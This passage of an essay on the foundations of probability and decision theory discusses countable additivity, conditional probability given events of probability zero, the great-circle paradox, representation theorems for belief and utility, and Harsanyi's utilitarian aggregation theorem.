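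Countable additivity rules out a lottery that has one ticket for every whole number from 1 upwards and gives each ticket the same probability of winning. If that probability were 0.001, the first 1,001 tickets would have a total probability of 1.001, which is impossible, and any other positive number leads to the same problem. So each ticket must have probability zero. But then, by countable additivity, the probability that some ticket wins is 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0, although one is certain to win. Without countable additivity, the lottery is consistent. Any finite set of tickets has probability zero, all the tickets together have probability 1, and the even-numbered tickets can have probability 1/2.

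Kolmogorov's argument from frequencies covers only the first five axioms. He thought it almost impossible to explain what the sixth means empirically, because any process that people can observe yields only a finite field of probability. He regarded infinite fields as idealized models, and wrote that he was restricting himself "arbitrarily" to those that satisfy the sixth axiom because this had proved expedient in many kinds of research.

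Limiting frequencies, which von Mises identified with probabilities, don't always satisfy countable additivity. If a clerk numbers receipts 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, each number appears once and so has a limiting frequency of zero. These frequencies sum to zero, but every receipt has a number, so the limiting frequency of receipts with some number is one.

### De Finetti's objection

De Finetti rejected countable additivity because he thought it wrongly forbids people to give every ticket in a countably infinite lottery the same probability. Easwaran, in *Why Countable Additivity?*, describes the position of de Finetti's followers that a rule for adding probabilities must be justified by what probability is, not by the useful theorems it yields.

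The axiom requires the tickets' probabilities to be more than slightly unequal. Since they add up to 1, some finite set of tickets must have a total probability above 0.99. If ticket n has probability 1/2ⁿ, for example, the first seven have a total of 127/128. Anyone who obeys the axiom is therefore almost certain that the winning number lies below some limit, and a person who knows nothing about how the lottery works can fairly ask why she should believe that.

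De Finetti's followers also say that countable additivity is an arbitrary place to stop. If someone throws an infinitely fine dart at a line from 0 to 1, with no part of the line favoured, each point has probability zero, but the dart is certain to hit one of them. Countable additivity permits this because the points, unlike the tickets, cannot be put in a numbered list. An additivity rule that covered every infinite collection would forbid it, and almost nobody wants such a rule. So an argument for countable additivity has to rule out the lottery without ruling out the dart.

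Suppose Ann has a credence of zero that any given ticket will win. By the standards of the finite Dutch book, zero is then a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if that ticket wins, so she should be willing to give away such a bet on every ticket. One ticket wins, so she pays out 1 and has received nothing. Jon Williamson published this argument in 1999. Easwaran points out that it proves too much, because by the same reasoning she would also give away a bet on every point of the line.

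He prefers a version that the philosopher Brian Skyrms suggested, in which Ann accepts only bets that are better than fair. She no longer gives bets away, but she will sell a bet on ticket 1 for 1/3, on ticket 2 for 1/9, on ticket 3 for 1/27 and so on. She receives 1/2 in total and has to pay out 1. A bookmaker can't do the same with the dart, because he would have to pay something for each of uncountably many bets, and uncountably many positive amounts always add up to infinity.

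This argument supports countable additivity without also supporting uncountable additivity, but it has a weakness that the finite version lacks. If two bets are each acceptable, they may reasonably count as acceptable together, and repeating this step covers any finite number of bets but not infinitely many. After selling a thousand bets, Ann has received almost 0.50 and has a credence of 1 that she will keep it all. The same is true at every later stage, and only the completed series guarantees a loss. Easwaran also has to assume that only a finite amount of money changes hands at the start. He reports that Vann McGee showed that without this limit, a bookmaker can exploit anyone who gives positive probability to infinitely many possibilities, whether or not they obey countable additivity.

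Easwaran's other argument, which doesn't involve betting, compares the fair lottery with a weighted one in which ticket n wins with probability 1/2ⁿ. Every ticket is more likely to win in the weighted lottery, so every ticket holder would prefer it, although both lotteries have the same tickets and exactly one winner. He considers this absurd and concludes that the numbers assigned to tickets in the fair lottery aren't probabilities. One could reply that some events are more likely in the fair lottery, such as a number above 10 winning, which has probability 1 there and 1/1,024 in the weighted one. Easwaran thinks this makes the problem worse, because each number above 10 is still more likely to win in the weighted lottery.

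### A lottery that leads to certainty

The most serious problem for the fair lottery arises when Ann learns which ticket won. Suppose somebody tossed a coin to choose between the fair lottery and the weighted one and did not tell her the result, so she has a credence of 1/2 in each. She then hears that ticket 4 won. Before the draw, her credence was 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 in "weighted lottery, and 4 wins" and 1/2 × 0 = 0 in "fair lottery, and 4 wins". Given that 4 won, the probability of the weighted lottery is therefore (1/32) / (1/32 + 0) = 1.

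Any other number would have had the same effect. Ann can work out before the draw that she will end up certain that the lottery is weighted whatever happens, yet her credence at that point is only 1/2. A bookmaker can profit from this by buying a bet on "weighted" from her for 0.51 before the draw and selling it back to her for 0.99 afterwards.

Probabilities are conglomerable if, for any set of possibilities of which exactly one must be true, no event is more probable given each of them than it is overall. Easwaran cites a proof from 1984 that conglomerability for every countable set of possibilities is equivalent to countable additivity. So anyone who gives up countable additivity faces some case like Ann's, even if it doesn't involve a lottery.

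*Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014) defends de Finetti. It holds that critics are mistaken to use the criterion of coherent betting against him, and calls this ironic because he developed the criterion himself. It admits that one remaining consequence "has all the appearances of a full-blown paradox", but argues that the fault lies with conditionalisation, the rule that someone who learns B should change her credence in A to what had been P(A given B). The paper rejects this rule as a general requirement on people whose credences are only finitely additive, so Ann can avoid her predicament by not following it.

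That is a serious drawback, since conditionalisation is the standard Bayesian account of learning. By contrast, *Beyond Finite Additivity* discusses a strongly paradoxical result of Lester Dubins about giving up countable additivity. It argues for a much weaker requirement that blocks the paradox. This requirement also forbids de Finetti's lottery, and the paper leaves open whether to adopt countable additivity as well.

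Fiorillo, Choi and Gómez-Ramírez (2025), in *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence*, keep equal probabilities by allowing infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and every other such fraction. Infinitely many infinitesimals can add up to 1. Fiorillo and colleagues allow them partly because they think a possible event should never have the same probability as an impossible one. But infinitesimals don't help Ann, because each ticket in the fair lottery would still be enormously less likely to win than the same ticket in the weighted one. Any winning number would therefore still make her all but certain of the weighted lottery.

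For credences, countable additivity seems to have corrected earlier usage. It rules out equal belief in every whole number, which is incompatible with conditionalisation, the usual way of learning from evidence, even though such a belief looks modest and harmless. This incompatibility is a much better reason for the axiom than its convenience in proofs. The reason doesn't apply to limiting frequencies, which nobody has to revise by conditionalisation, so a strict follower of von Mises can continue to do without countable additivity.

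### Hájek against the ratio

Kolmogorov defines P(A given B) as P(A and B) divided by P(B), which has no value when P(B) is zero because the ratio is then 0/0.

Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the ratio P(A ∩ B)/P(B) isn't a definition of conditional probability. Anyone may introduce "P(A | B)" as shorthand for the ratio, but people who read it as "the probability of A given B" then rely on what they already believe about learning, deciding and sentences with "if". A technical term like "zero-sum game" means whatever its inventors stipulated, whereas a definition could get a familiar word like "game" wrong. Hájek argues that "conditional probability" is like "game" in this respect. In Carnap's terms, the ratio is an explication and should be judged as one.

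Hájek thinks it fails in several kinds of case:

| Condition B | Question | Answer | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random point on the earth's surface lies on the equator | Is it in the western hemisphere? | 1/2 | Zero, because a line has no area |
| A die has landed even, though Ann has already learned that it landed odd | Did it land even? | 1 | Zero |
| The Democrats win the next election | Does this fair coin land heads? | 1/2 | Vague, covering a range of values |
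| Somebody tosses this fair coin | Does it land heads? | 1/2 | None, because nobody has said anything about whether he will toss it |

Cases with probability zero are common. At most two incompatible events can each have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on. The points on a line that have positive probability can therefore be put in a numbered list, and nearly all points would be missing from it. Hájek proves a similar theorem, that every assignment of probabilities to a large enough collection of events gives uncountably many of them a probability that is zero, infinitesimal or vague, or no probability at all. He doesn't think infinitesimals solve the problem, because nobody can specify which infinitesimal is meant.

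The last two rows of the table are harder to dismiss than the first two because they involve only an ordinary coin. A defender of the ratio might answer that, whatever exact probability a person gave to the coin being tossed, half of it would go to heads, so the ratio must be 1/2. Hájek replies that this is a different and more complicated analysis, which looks at all the exact probabilities a person could adopt. He adds that it is circular, because the person's conditional beliefs help determine which ones she could adopt.

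Another defence is that people can know a ratio without knowing its terms, as when two children balance on a seesaw and so must weigh the same. But the children have weights, whereas someone who has never thought about whether a stranger will toss a coin may have no credence in it, and a ratio of credences requires credences. Hájek adds that a decision-maker needs the probability of each outcome given each of her options, but several philosophers deny that she can have credences about what she will choose.

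In these cases, the definition has been corrected to fit how conditional probability is used. Hájek rejects the ratio only as the meaning of "given" and still accepts it as a constraint. If P(A and B) and P(B) both have exact values and P(B) isn't zero, P(A given B) must equal their ratio. Every calculation with the fair and loaded dice is therefore still correct.

### Conditional probability as a primitive term

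Hájek would rather start from conditional probability, as the axioms of Rényi and Popper do. P(A given B) is then a primitive term, and the ordinary probability of A is its probability given something that must be true. In Popper's theory any statement can be the condition, while Rényi's requires one to specify which events can be. The axiom that replaces the ratio is a rule for multiplication:

P(A and B, given C) = P(A, given B and C) × P(B, given C)

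If C is something that must be true, the rule becomes P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B). When P(B) is positive, dividing both sides by P(B) gives Kolmogorov's ratio. When P(B) is zero, the equation becomes 0 = P(A given B) × 0, which holds for any value of P(A given B).

The rule still has consequences for events of probability zero. Suppose the points 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 each have probability 1/3, given that the dart hit one of them. Then the rule requires 1/3 = P(1/4, given 1/4 or 3/4) × 2/3, so the conditional probability on the right is 1/2. But the axioms don't determine the original thirds. If the first point instead had probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, the answer would be 2/3.

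Hájek finds it obvious that the two points are equally probable. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, shows that such intuitions are weak evidence. In a version of his example with squares, a machine cuts a square whose area is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 square metre. Given that the area is either 1/4 or 3/4, each seems to have probability 1/2. The side of the square is then either 0.5 metres or about 0.866 metres. Over many squares, however, the side will be within a millimetre of 0.866 about 1.73 times as often as it is within a millimetre of 0.5, which suggests that the smaller square has probability 1 / 2.73, or 0.366. The two probabilities differ even though the squares and the condition are the same.

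One could stipulate that, whenever each individual value has probability zero, any two values are equally probable given that one of them occurred. This restores consistency, but Myrvold notes the odd result that 1/2 and 9/10 are equally probable, given that one of them occurred, even if the quantity almost always falls extremely close to 1/2.

Symmetry can also conflict with countable additivity. Suppose the dart hit a fraction, such as 2/3 or 5/17. By symmetry, the probability that it lies in any given part of the line should equal the length of that part, so each fraction must have probability zero. But fractions can be put in a numbered list, so this is the same problem as de Finetti's lottery. Anyone who wants to keep both symmetry and countable additivity has to refuse to condition on the dart having hit a fraction.

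Statisticians seem to use conditions of probability zero routinely. For example, they calculate that a coin whose probability of heads is exactly 0.6 has probability 0.215 of landing heads seven times in ten tosses, even when they spread their credence so evenly over the possible values that "exactly 0.6" has probability zero. Myrvold answers that they can treat the 0.215 as a value of an auxiliary function that helps them calculate probabilities given conditions with positive probability, such as "between 0.59 and 0.61". This describes the calculation fairly, but it is hard to believe that anyone understands the 0.215 that way.

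Both approaches remain in use because they serve different purposes. Pruss (2011) considers two random numbers with the same unconditional probabilities, one of which can equal 1/2 while the other can't. Given that the number is 1/2 or 3/4, the probability that it is 1/2 is intuitively one half for the first number and zero for the second, so no formula that uses only unconditional probabilities can give both answers. He accepts this as a point about the ordinary concept, but adds that it "doesn't matter" to him when he works as a probability theorist.

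### The great circle

Kolmogorov knew that the ratio fails for conditions of probability zero, and discussed the best-known example, which came from Borel. Suppose that a meteorite is equally likely to land anywhere on the earth, treated as a perfect sphere. Given that it lands on the great circle through Greenwich and both poles, how probable is it that it lands within 45 degrees of the equator?

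Half of the circle's length lies within 45 degrees of the equator, so the answer seems to be 1/2. But a fraction sin 45°, or about 0.707, of the earth's surface lies within 45 degrees of the equator, because the regions near the poles are small. Every point lies on some circle through the poles, and no such circle is special, so it would be strange for the probability to be 1/2 on each circle but 0.707 overall.

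Each answer results from a different way of approaching the circle. The first uses all the points within one degree of longitude of the circle. This region is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles, and 0.707 of its area lies within 45 degrees of the equator. The proportion is the same for a tenth or a thousandth of a degree. The second uses all the points within 100 kilometres of the circle. This strip has the same width everywhere, and as it becomes thinner, the proportion of its area within 45 degrees of the equator approaches 1/2. Both regions shrink to the same circle, and each has positive probability until it becomes the circle itself, so the ratio is correct at every step before then.

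Kolmogorov concluded that conditional probabilities given a condition of probability zero are defined only relative to a family of conditions that includes it. For the circles through the poles, his definition assigns each circle a value so that averaging the values over any range of longitudes gives the right probability for that range. If a range covers a tenth of the earth's surface, the part of it within 45 degrees of the equator covers 0.0707 of the surface, so the values must be 0.707. Values of 1/2 would give only 0.05. If the same great circle instead belongs to the family of circles parallel to it, the strip is the relevant approximation and the natural value is 1/2.

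Strictly, his definition fixes the values only for nearly all members of a family, so changing the value for the Greenwich circle alone would not affect any average.

Hájek points out that shrinking regions can give almost any answer. In his equator question, strips that are wider in the west than in the east give the western hemisphere a probability above 1/2, and one needs a reason to exclude them. He also notes that Kolmogorov's general definition still relies on unconditional probabilities, so it doesn't help with the coin that somebody may or may not toss.

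Taking conditional probability as primitive doesn't remove the difficulty either. Requiring that rotating the sphere make no difference gives 1/2, and Myrvold constructs a consistent system that meets this requirement and allows conditioning on every circle. But in that system the probability of landing near the equator is 1/2 given each circle through the poles and 0.707 overall, so conglomerability fails, as it did in Ann's lottery.

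The correct probability usually depends on how someone learned that the meteorite landed on the circle. If an instrument reports longitude and shows that the meteorite landed on the Greenwich circle to the nearest tenth of a degree, 0.707 is correct. If it reports distance from the circle and shows zero to the nearest kilometre, the answer is almost exactly 1/2. Rescorla (2015), in *Some epistemological ramifications*, defends Kolmogorov on related grounds. He calls the paradox a Frege case, in which a person can rationally have different beliefs about one thing because she thinks of it in two ways, as people once did about the morning star and the evening star, which are both Venus. On this view, the mathematics corrects ordinary usage, because "given that it landed on this circle" is an incomplete condition that sounds complete.

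## What preference axioms say about belief and utility

The disputes about countable additivity and conditional probability concern exact numerical credences, but few people have noticed such numbers in their own minds. Decision theorists try to derive credences, along with numbers for how much a person wants things, from her preferences between options, which are more familiar. They use representation theorems, which prove that numerical functions can describe any preferences that obey certain axioms.

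### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered a person choosing among lotteries, which give each of several outcomes a stated probability. Many versions of their axioms exist, as *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes. A common one has four:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
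2. Transitivity: if she likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, she likes P at least as much as R.
3. Continuity: if she prefers P to Q and Q to R, then some mixture of P and R is better than Q in her eyes, and some other mixture of them is worse.
4. Independence: if she prefers P to Q, she also prefers a chance of P, with R otherwise, to the same chance of Q, with R otherwise.

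An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Suppose Ann would rather spend a week in Rome than by the lake, and rather by the lake than at home. Let Rome have utility 1 and home utility 0. The axioms imply that there is exactly one probability q at which she is indifferent between the lake for certain and a lottery that gives her Rome with probability q and home otherwise. If q is 0.7, the lake has utility 0.7. By the independence axiom, she is also indifferent to replacing the lake with this lottery wherever the lake appears as a prize in another lottery. An even chance of the lake or home is therefore equivalent, for her, to a 35% chance of Rome and home otherwise. Ann prefers whichever lottery is equivalent to the larger chance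 of Rome, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If home were assigned 20 and Rome 120, the lake would get 90. Any other utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries correctly has the form a·u + b, where a is positive. So it makes no sense to say that Ann wants Rome twice as much as the lake, or more than Ben does. But on every such scale, the step from home to the lake is 7/3 as large as the step from the lake to Rome.

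### Savage's derivation of credences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage derived them as well in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, a person chooses among acts, and an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, leads to "wet" if it rains and "dry with free hands" if it doesn't. His main axioms are, in outline:

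1. Her preferences among acts are complete and transitive.
2. If two acts have the same outcomes in some states, her preference between the acts doesn't depend on what those shared outcomes are. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
3. Her preference between two outcomes is the same in every event that she doesn't rule out.
4. If she would rather bet on A than on B for one prize, she would also rather bet on A for any other prize.
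5. She prefers some outcome to some other.
6. If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so minor that changing the outcome of either act in any one of them would not reverse her preference.

A seventh axiom deals with acts that have infinitely many possible outcomes.

For Savage, a person considers A more likely than B if she would rather win a prize if A happens than if B happens. A wheel with 1,000 sectors can turn such comparisons into numbers, provided Ann is equally happy to bet on any sector. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 300 sectors, but would rather bet on any 301 sectors than on rain, her probability for rain lies between 0.300 and 0.301. Savage doesn't assume a wheel, but his sixth axiom provides enough small events to measure probabilities in the same way. The axiom requires infinitely many states, so its role in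 the proof is much the same as that of density in Cox's theorem.

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function p, and a utility function u unique up to replacing u with a·u + b (a > 0), such that she prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The axioms do not imply that p is countably additive, so she may regard de Finetti's lottery as fair.

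### Two readings of utility

The claim that the lake has a utility of 0.7 for Ann can mean two things. It may only summarize her choices, meaning that she would accept a lottery with more than a 70% chance of Rome in place of the lake and refuse one with less. Or it may describe how strongly she wants to go to the lake, a state of mind that helps explain her choices. The philosopher Samir Okasha calls these the behaviouristic and mentalistic interpretations, and says that economists typically favour the first and philosophers the second.

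On the behaviouristic reading, saying that Ann chose the lake because it had a higher expected utility doesn't explain her choice, since the utilities only restate her preferences. Likewise, the advice to maximize expected utility is only the advice to have preferences that satisfy the axioms. Okasha thinks the mentalistic reading is better for describing people, but that normative decision theory needs the behaviouristic one. Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend the mentalistic reading for economics. They compare beliefs and preferences to electrons, which nobody observes directly but which the best theories refer to.

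Johanna Thoma defends the economists' practice of basing preferences on choices, but concedes that one needs some facts about an agent's mind to say what the options are. A man who drinks vinegar because he mistook it for water has not shown that he prefers vinegar. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019), in *What are axiomatizations good for?*, discuss a related example by the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest who likes apples always takes the second largest in the bowl so as not to look greedy. Which of two apples he takes can depend on what else is in the bowl, so no utility function on apples alone fits his choices. One can fit them by describing each option as an apple together with the impression that taking it makes on the host, but only if one knows why he chose as he did.

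Dekel and Lipman (2009), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, take a position between the two readings. They distinguish a model's predictions from its "story", such as the story that people form credences and weigh utilities by them. They don't believe this story is literally true, but think a plausible story is a reason to trust a model's predictions in new situations. For example, one could explain that a man buys house insurance by saying that he likes insurance policies or that he dislikes risk. The second explanation is better because it also leads to predictions about his investments. An economist can still use it to predict his car insurance purchases even if he occasionally plays poker with friends.

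For this purpose, the utilities need only be useful. Finding out what Ann believes or what is good for her also requires a bridge principle that connects p and u with her mind or welfare.

### Zynda's alternative credences

Suppose Ann's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms and his representation theorem gives her p(rain) = 0.3. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, argues that her preferences are also consistent with degrees of belief that break the rules of probability, such as b = 9p + 1. An impossible event has b = 1 and a certain one has b = 10. For rain and no rain, b is 3.7 and 7.3, which add up to 11 instead of 10.

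Someone with these degrees of belief would choose badly if she used them to weight utilities in the usual way. But if she subtracts 1 from each degree of belief before weighting the utilities and adding them up, the total is always nine times the expected utility, so she ranks every act as Ann does. We therefore cannot tell from Ann's preferences whether she combines p with the first rule or b with the second.

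The quantity b seems to be merely p on another scale, as Fahrenheit is to Celsius. The step from p = 0.5 to 0.7 is twice the step from 0.7 to 0.8, and the same is true of the corresponding values of b. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that the range from 0 to 1 is a convention for representing strength of belief.

The reply doesn't cover every alternative. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give the function 1/(1 − p) − 2, with an infinite value for certainty. It ranks events in the same order as p, but its values for 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 are 0, 1.33 and 3, so the step from 0.7 to 0.8 is now larger than the step from 0.5 to 0.7. With a suitable rule of combination, this function also fits all of Ann's preferences.

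Zynda concludes that the only real features of a person's beliefs are those that all such representations share. On this view, Ann really does consider no rain more likely than rain, but there is no fact about how much more likely she considers it. Meacham and Weisberg object that this leaves out too much. Hardly anyone needs to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. People take longer to choose between staking it on Bush being an alien and on Dick Cheney being one, presumably because their credences in the two are so close. *Realism and representations in decision theory* responds to the alternative representations with a "structural realism" about belief, which it contrasts with Zynda's weaker realism.

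### When utility depends on the state

Zynda's b ranks events by likelihood in the same order as p. Other representations rank them differently, though they keep ordinary probabilities and expected utility.

Robert Aumann, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, described a man whose wife may die. Suppose, to add numbers, that the man is as willing to bet 100 euros on her survival as on her death. Savage's theorem then gives him a credence of 1/2 in each. But perhaps he would enjoy money only half as much without her, and thinks her death twice as likely as her survival:

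| | She lives | She dies |
|---|---|---|
| Credence according to Savage's theorem | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Utility of the prize | 1 | 1 |
| Alternative credence | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Alternative utility of the prize | 1.5 | 0.75 |

In both descriptions, credence times utility is 1/2 in each state. If all his utilities are multiplied by 1.5 in the first state and by 0.75 in the second, the products match for every prize, so the two descriptions rank all bets the same way. The p in Savage's theorem is unique only among representations that give each outcome the same utility in every state. The man's preferences can satisfy all the axioms even if his actual utilities vary by state.

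Aumann also raised an easier case, in which the outcomes are a swimsuit and an umbrella. A person's preference between them depends on the weather, so the third axiom fails. Savage replied that one should describe outcomes more fully, for example as "lying by the pool on a sunny day". He also joked that, by this reasoning, he wouldn't mind being hanged as long as his health and reputation survived. When the axioms fail, the theorist at least learns that something is wrong with the description. In the husband's case they hold, so the theorist gets no such warning. As Gilboa and colleagues point out, one could ask the husband what he believes, though economists tend to distrust such answers.

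This problem is more serious than Zynda's because even the judgement that two events are equally likely depends on an assumption about utility that choices cannot confirm.

### Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

Savage's theorem also requires preferences among some very strange acts. If "lying by the pool on a sunny day" is an outcome, there must be an act that leads to it even when it rains. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided such acts by letting a person rank propositions according to how much she would welcome the news that they are true. Her own options are propositions too, such as "I take the umbrella". If A and B are incompatible, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

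des(A or B) = [P(A) des(A) + P(B) des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory. By one of the axioms, if Ann prefers A to B and the two are incompatible, she ranks "A or B" between them. The theorem yields a probability function and a desirability function, but usually many such pairs fit the same preferences.

Suppose Ann has credence 1/2 in a dry day, with desirability 1, and credence 1/2 in a wet one, with desirability −1. A proposition that is certain to be true then has desirability 0. If we multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + d/3, where d is its desirability, and divide d by the same number, "dry" gets credence 2/3 and desirability 3/4, while "wet" gets credence 1/3 and desirability −3/2. The new probabilities still add up to 1, and the averaging formula still holds. The ranking is unchanged as long as every original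 desirability is above −3, because d/(1 + d/3) then increases with d.

The preferences determine the probabilities uniquely only if there is no upper or lower limit on how good or bad things can be. In 1999, the philosopher James Joyce made the probabilities unique in another way, by adding "more likely than" as a second primitive term. This is reasonable, but it gives up the aim of deriving belief from preference alone.

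### Are people what the theorems describe?

Even when a representation is unique, it may not describe anyone's actual state of mind. Meacham and Weisberg point out that one can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires after a blow to the head but keeps his own preferences. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but still prefers to keep her safe. A representation theorem would assign him his old credences and utilities because it uses only his preferences. Replying that such a man is psychologically impossible assumes a law that connects preferences with beliefs and desires.

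Meacham and Weisberg argue that such a law must be either an empirical claim or a stipulation, and that neither will do. As an empirical claim about actual people, it conflicts with the evidence. Many people would drive across town to pay 40 dollars instead of 50 for groceries, but not to pay 2,285 dollars instead of 2,295 for a computer. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found violations of independence in versions of a problem by the economist Maurice Allais. In one version, people choose in each row:

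| Option 1 | Option 2 | Most people choose |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 for certain | 2,500 with probability 0.33, 2,400 with probability 0.66, otherwise nothing | Option 1 |
| 2,400 with probability 0.34, otherwise nothing | 2,500 with probability 0.33, otherwise nothing | Option 2 |

If "nothing" has utility 0, the usual choice in the first row means that 0.34 × u(2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u(2,500). The usual choice in the second row means the opposite, so no utility function fits both.

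A weaker claim is that expected utility theory is approximately true of people. Meacham and Weisberg answer that other equally general theories predict choices better, and that a rough approximation can't give "credence" the precise meaning people wanted from the theorem. A still weaker claim is that p and u would describe people's minds if their preferences satisfied the axioms. But people could come to have such preferences in many ways, including the husband's, and there is almost no evidence about which it would be.

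One can instead stipulate that "credence" and "utility" mean whatever the theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg judge this axiomatic definition by Carnap's four requirements. It is simple and exact, but people who violate the axioms would have no credences, so the new concept applies to few of the old cases and is of little use in describing, predicting or advising people. The claim that people with credences and utilities ought to maximize expected utility also becomes trivial, because they all do so by definition.

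The same gap undermines a popular argument that people ought to have probabilistic credences and maximize expected utility because their preferences ought to satisfy the axioms. Suppose Jones wants to drink a glass of fine whisky more than anything else, but prefers pouring it down the sink to drinking it. A possible puritan who maximizes expected utility can have the same preferences, so the axioms give no ground for criticizing Jones.

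Christensen tried to close the gap with a norm instead of a law. He proposed that someone who is more confident of B than of A should prefer winning a prize if B occurs to winning the same prize if A occurs. Meacham and Weisberg reply that b and the other alternatives to p satisfy this norm equally well, because they rank events in the same order as p.

The best defence of the theorems treats them as part of a method of measurement. In *Ramsey's representation theorem*, Bradley (2004) argues that we must understand Ramsey's theorem, an ancestor of Savage's, as a solution to the problem of measuring partial belief. Measuring a quantity is different from defining it. A mercury thermometer measures temperature because mercury expands steadily with heat, and physicists can check this with other instruments. Choices could measure credences in the same way if people chose at least roughly by expected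 utility and the prizes were equally welcome in every state. We can check the credences measured from a person's choices against what she says, or against her bets for other prizes.

This answers the argument about Holmes, since no instrument works under all conditions. It doesn't answer the evidence from Allais's problem, but a psychologist could base the measurement on a more accurate theory. Meacham and Weisberg explicitly set aside representation theorems for such theories. *Qualitative grounds of quantitative probability* accepts that the usual theorems don't guarantee that p measures confidence, and looks for a theorem that does guarantee it under a realist interpretation. So the theorems can help to measure belief and desire, but only with a bridge principle supported by independent evidence.

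### Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism

Utilitarians hold that one situation is better than another if it contains more welfare in total. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi used expected utility theory to argue for this. His aggregation theorem concerns a fixed group of people and has three conditions:

1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
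2. So does the ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is a Pareto condition.

It follows that a weighted sum of the individual utilities represents overall goodness. Harsanyi had another argument, in which an impartial observer ranks societies as if he had an equal chance of being any of their members. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, examines both arguments and agrees with Sen's objection that they do not establish utilitarianism.

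The objection is that Harsanyi adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which nothing in the theorem connects with amounts of welfare. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* notes that any increasing transformation of a von Neumann–Morgenstern function, such as its square, also represents the preferences. The expected value of the transformed function may not rank lotteries in order of preference, but according to the objection, a measure of welfare doesn't need to have that property.

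Suppose we could measure welfare independently, and each person's utility is the square root of her welfare. She is then indifferent between a welfare of 25 for certain and an even chance of 100 or 0. If two people have welfare levels of 100 and 0, their total welfare is higher than if both have 36 (100 against 72), but their total utility is lower (10 against 12). Someone who prefers the equal distribution because its total utility is higher looks more like a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the welfare of people who are badly off, than a classical utilitarian.

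Sen therefore called the aggregation theorem "primarily a representation theorem", as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report. They add that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to endorse his criticism without examining it further. Harsanyi never really answered it. He complained that Sen would have people choose policies by summing utilities while using words that disguised their utilitarianism.

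Harsanyi's conditions do more than relabel the sum, which strengthens his complaint. Suppose that (100, 0) and (0, 100) are equally good overall, and compare a coin toss between them with (36, 36) for certain. The toss gives each person an expected utility of 5, while (36, 36) gives each of them 6. By the Pareto condition, (36, 36) is better overall than the toss. But the toss is exactly as good as (100, 0), since its two results are equally good. So (36, 36) must be better than (100, 0). Anyone who adds up welfare instead has to prefer the toss, even though both people would prefer (36, 36).

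Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "welfare" ever had the precise meaning that the Sen-Weymark objection requires. Suppose someone moving cubic packages through doorways asks whether a package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer depends on whether he means twice the side length, face area or volume. People may agree on which packages are bigger even if their usage doesn't settle which of these "twice as big" means. Greaves tentatively concludes that "welfare" was similar before the 1940s, in that people could say which lives went better but their usage did not fully determine how to compare the sizes of the differences.

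If so, Harsanyi was free to make the word precise by using von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, much as physicists had to decide what "mass" should mean in special relativity. In Newton's theory, mass was both independent of velocity and equal to momentum divided by velocity. No single quantity in special relativity has both properties, so textbooks define mass by one of them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility to temperature, which was at first only an ordering of warmer and colder and acquired a proper scale as the theory of heat developed.

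Greaves rejects two simpler ways to settle the dispute. The first is strict operationalism, which holds that a quantity has meaning only if there is a procedure for measuring it. This would exclude even force and mass, since no measurement defines either on its own. The second is Sen's appeal to introspection about "welfare levels and gaps", but feeling that a word has a precise meaning doesn't give it one. Greaves accepts a separate objection, that the theorem supports only a weighted sum, because each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit and preferences alone don't show how many units of Ann's utility equal one of Ben's.

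Greaves's reply about the word "welfare" is convincing if the word's older meaning really was indeterminate. If people did mean a definite quantity that differs from utility, Harsanyi's conditions imply that adding up this quantity is the wrong way to rank situations. The dispute is then about the conditions, some of which are open to doubt. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying expected utility theory to overall goodness. If only one of two people can have a kidney, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright, but Harsanyi's sum ranks the two procedures equally if the two outcomes are equally good. Opponents of utilitarianism have more to gain from this objection than from the one about the word "welfare".

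### When axiomatizations are useful

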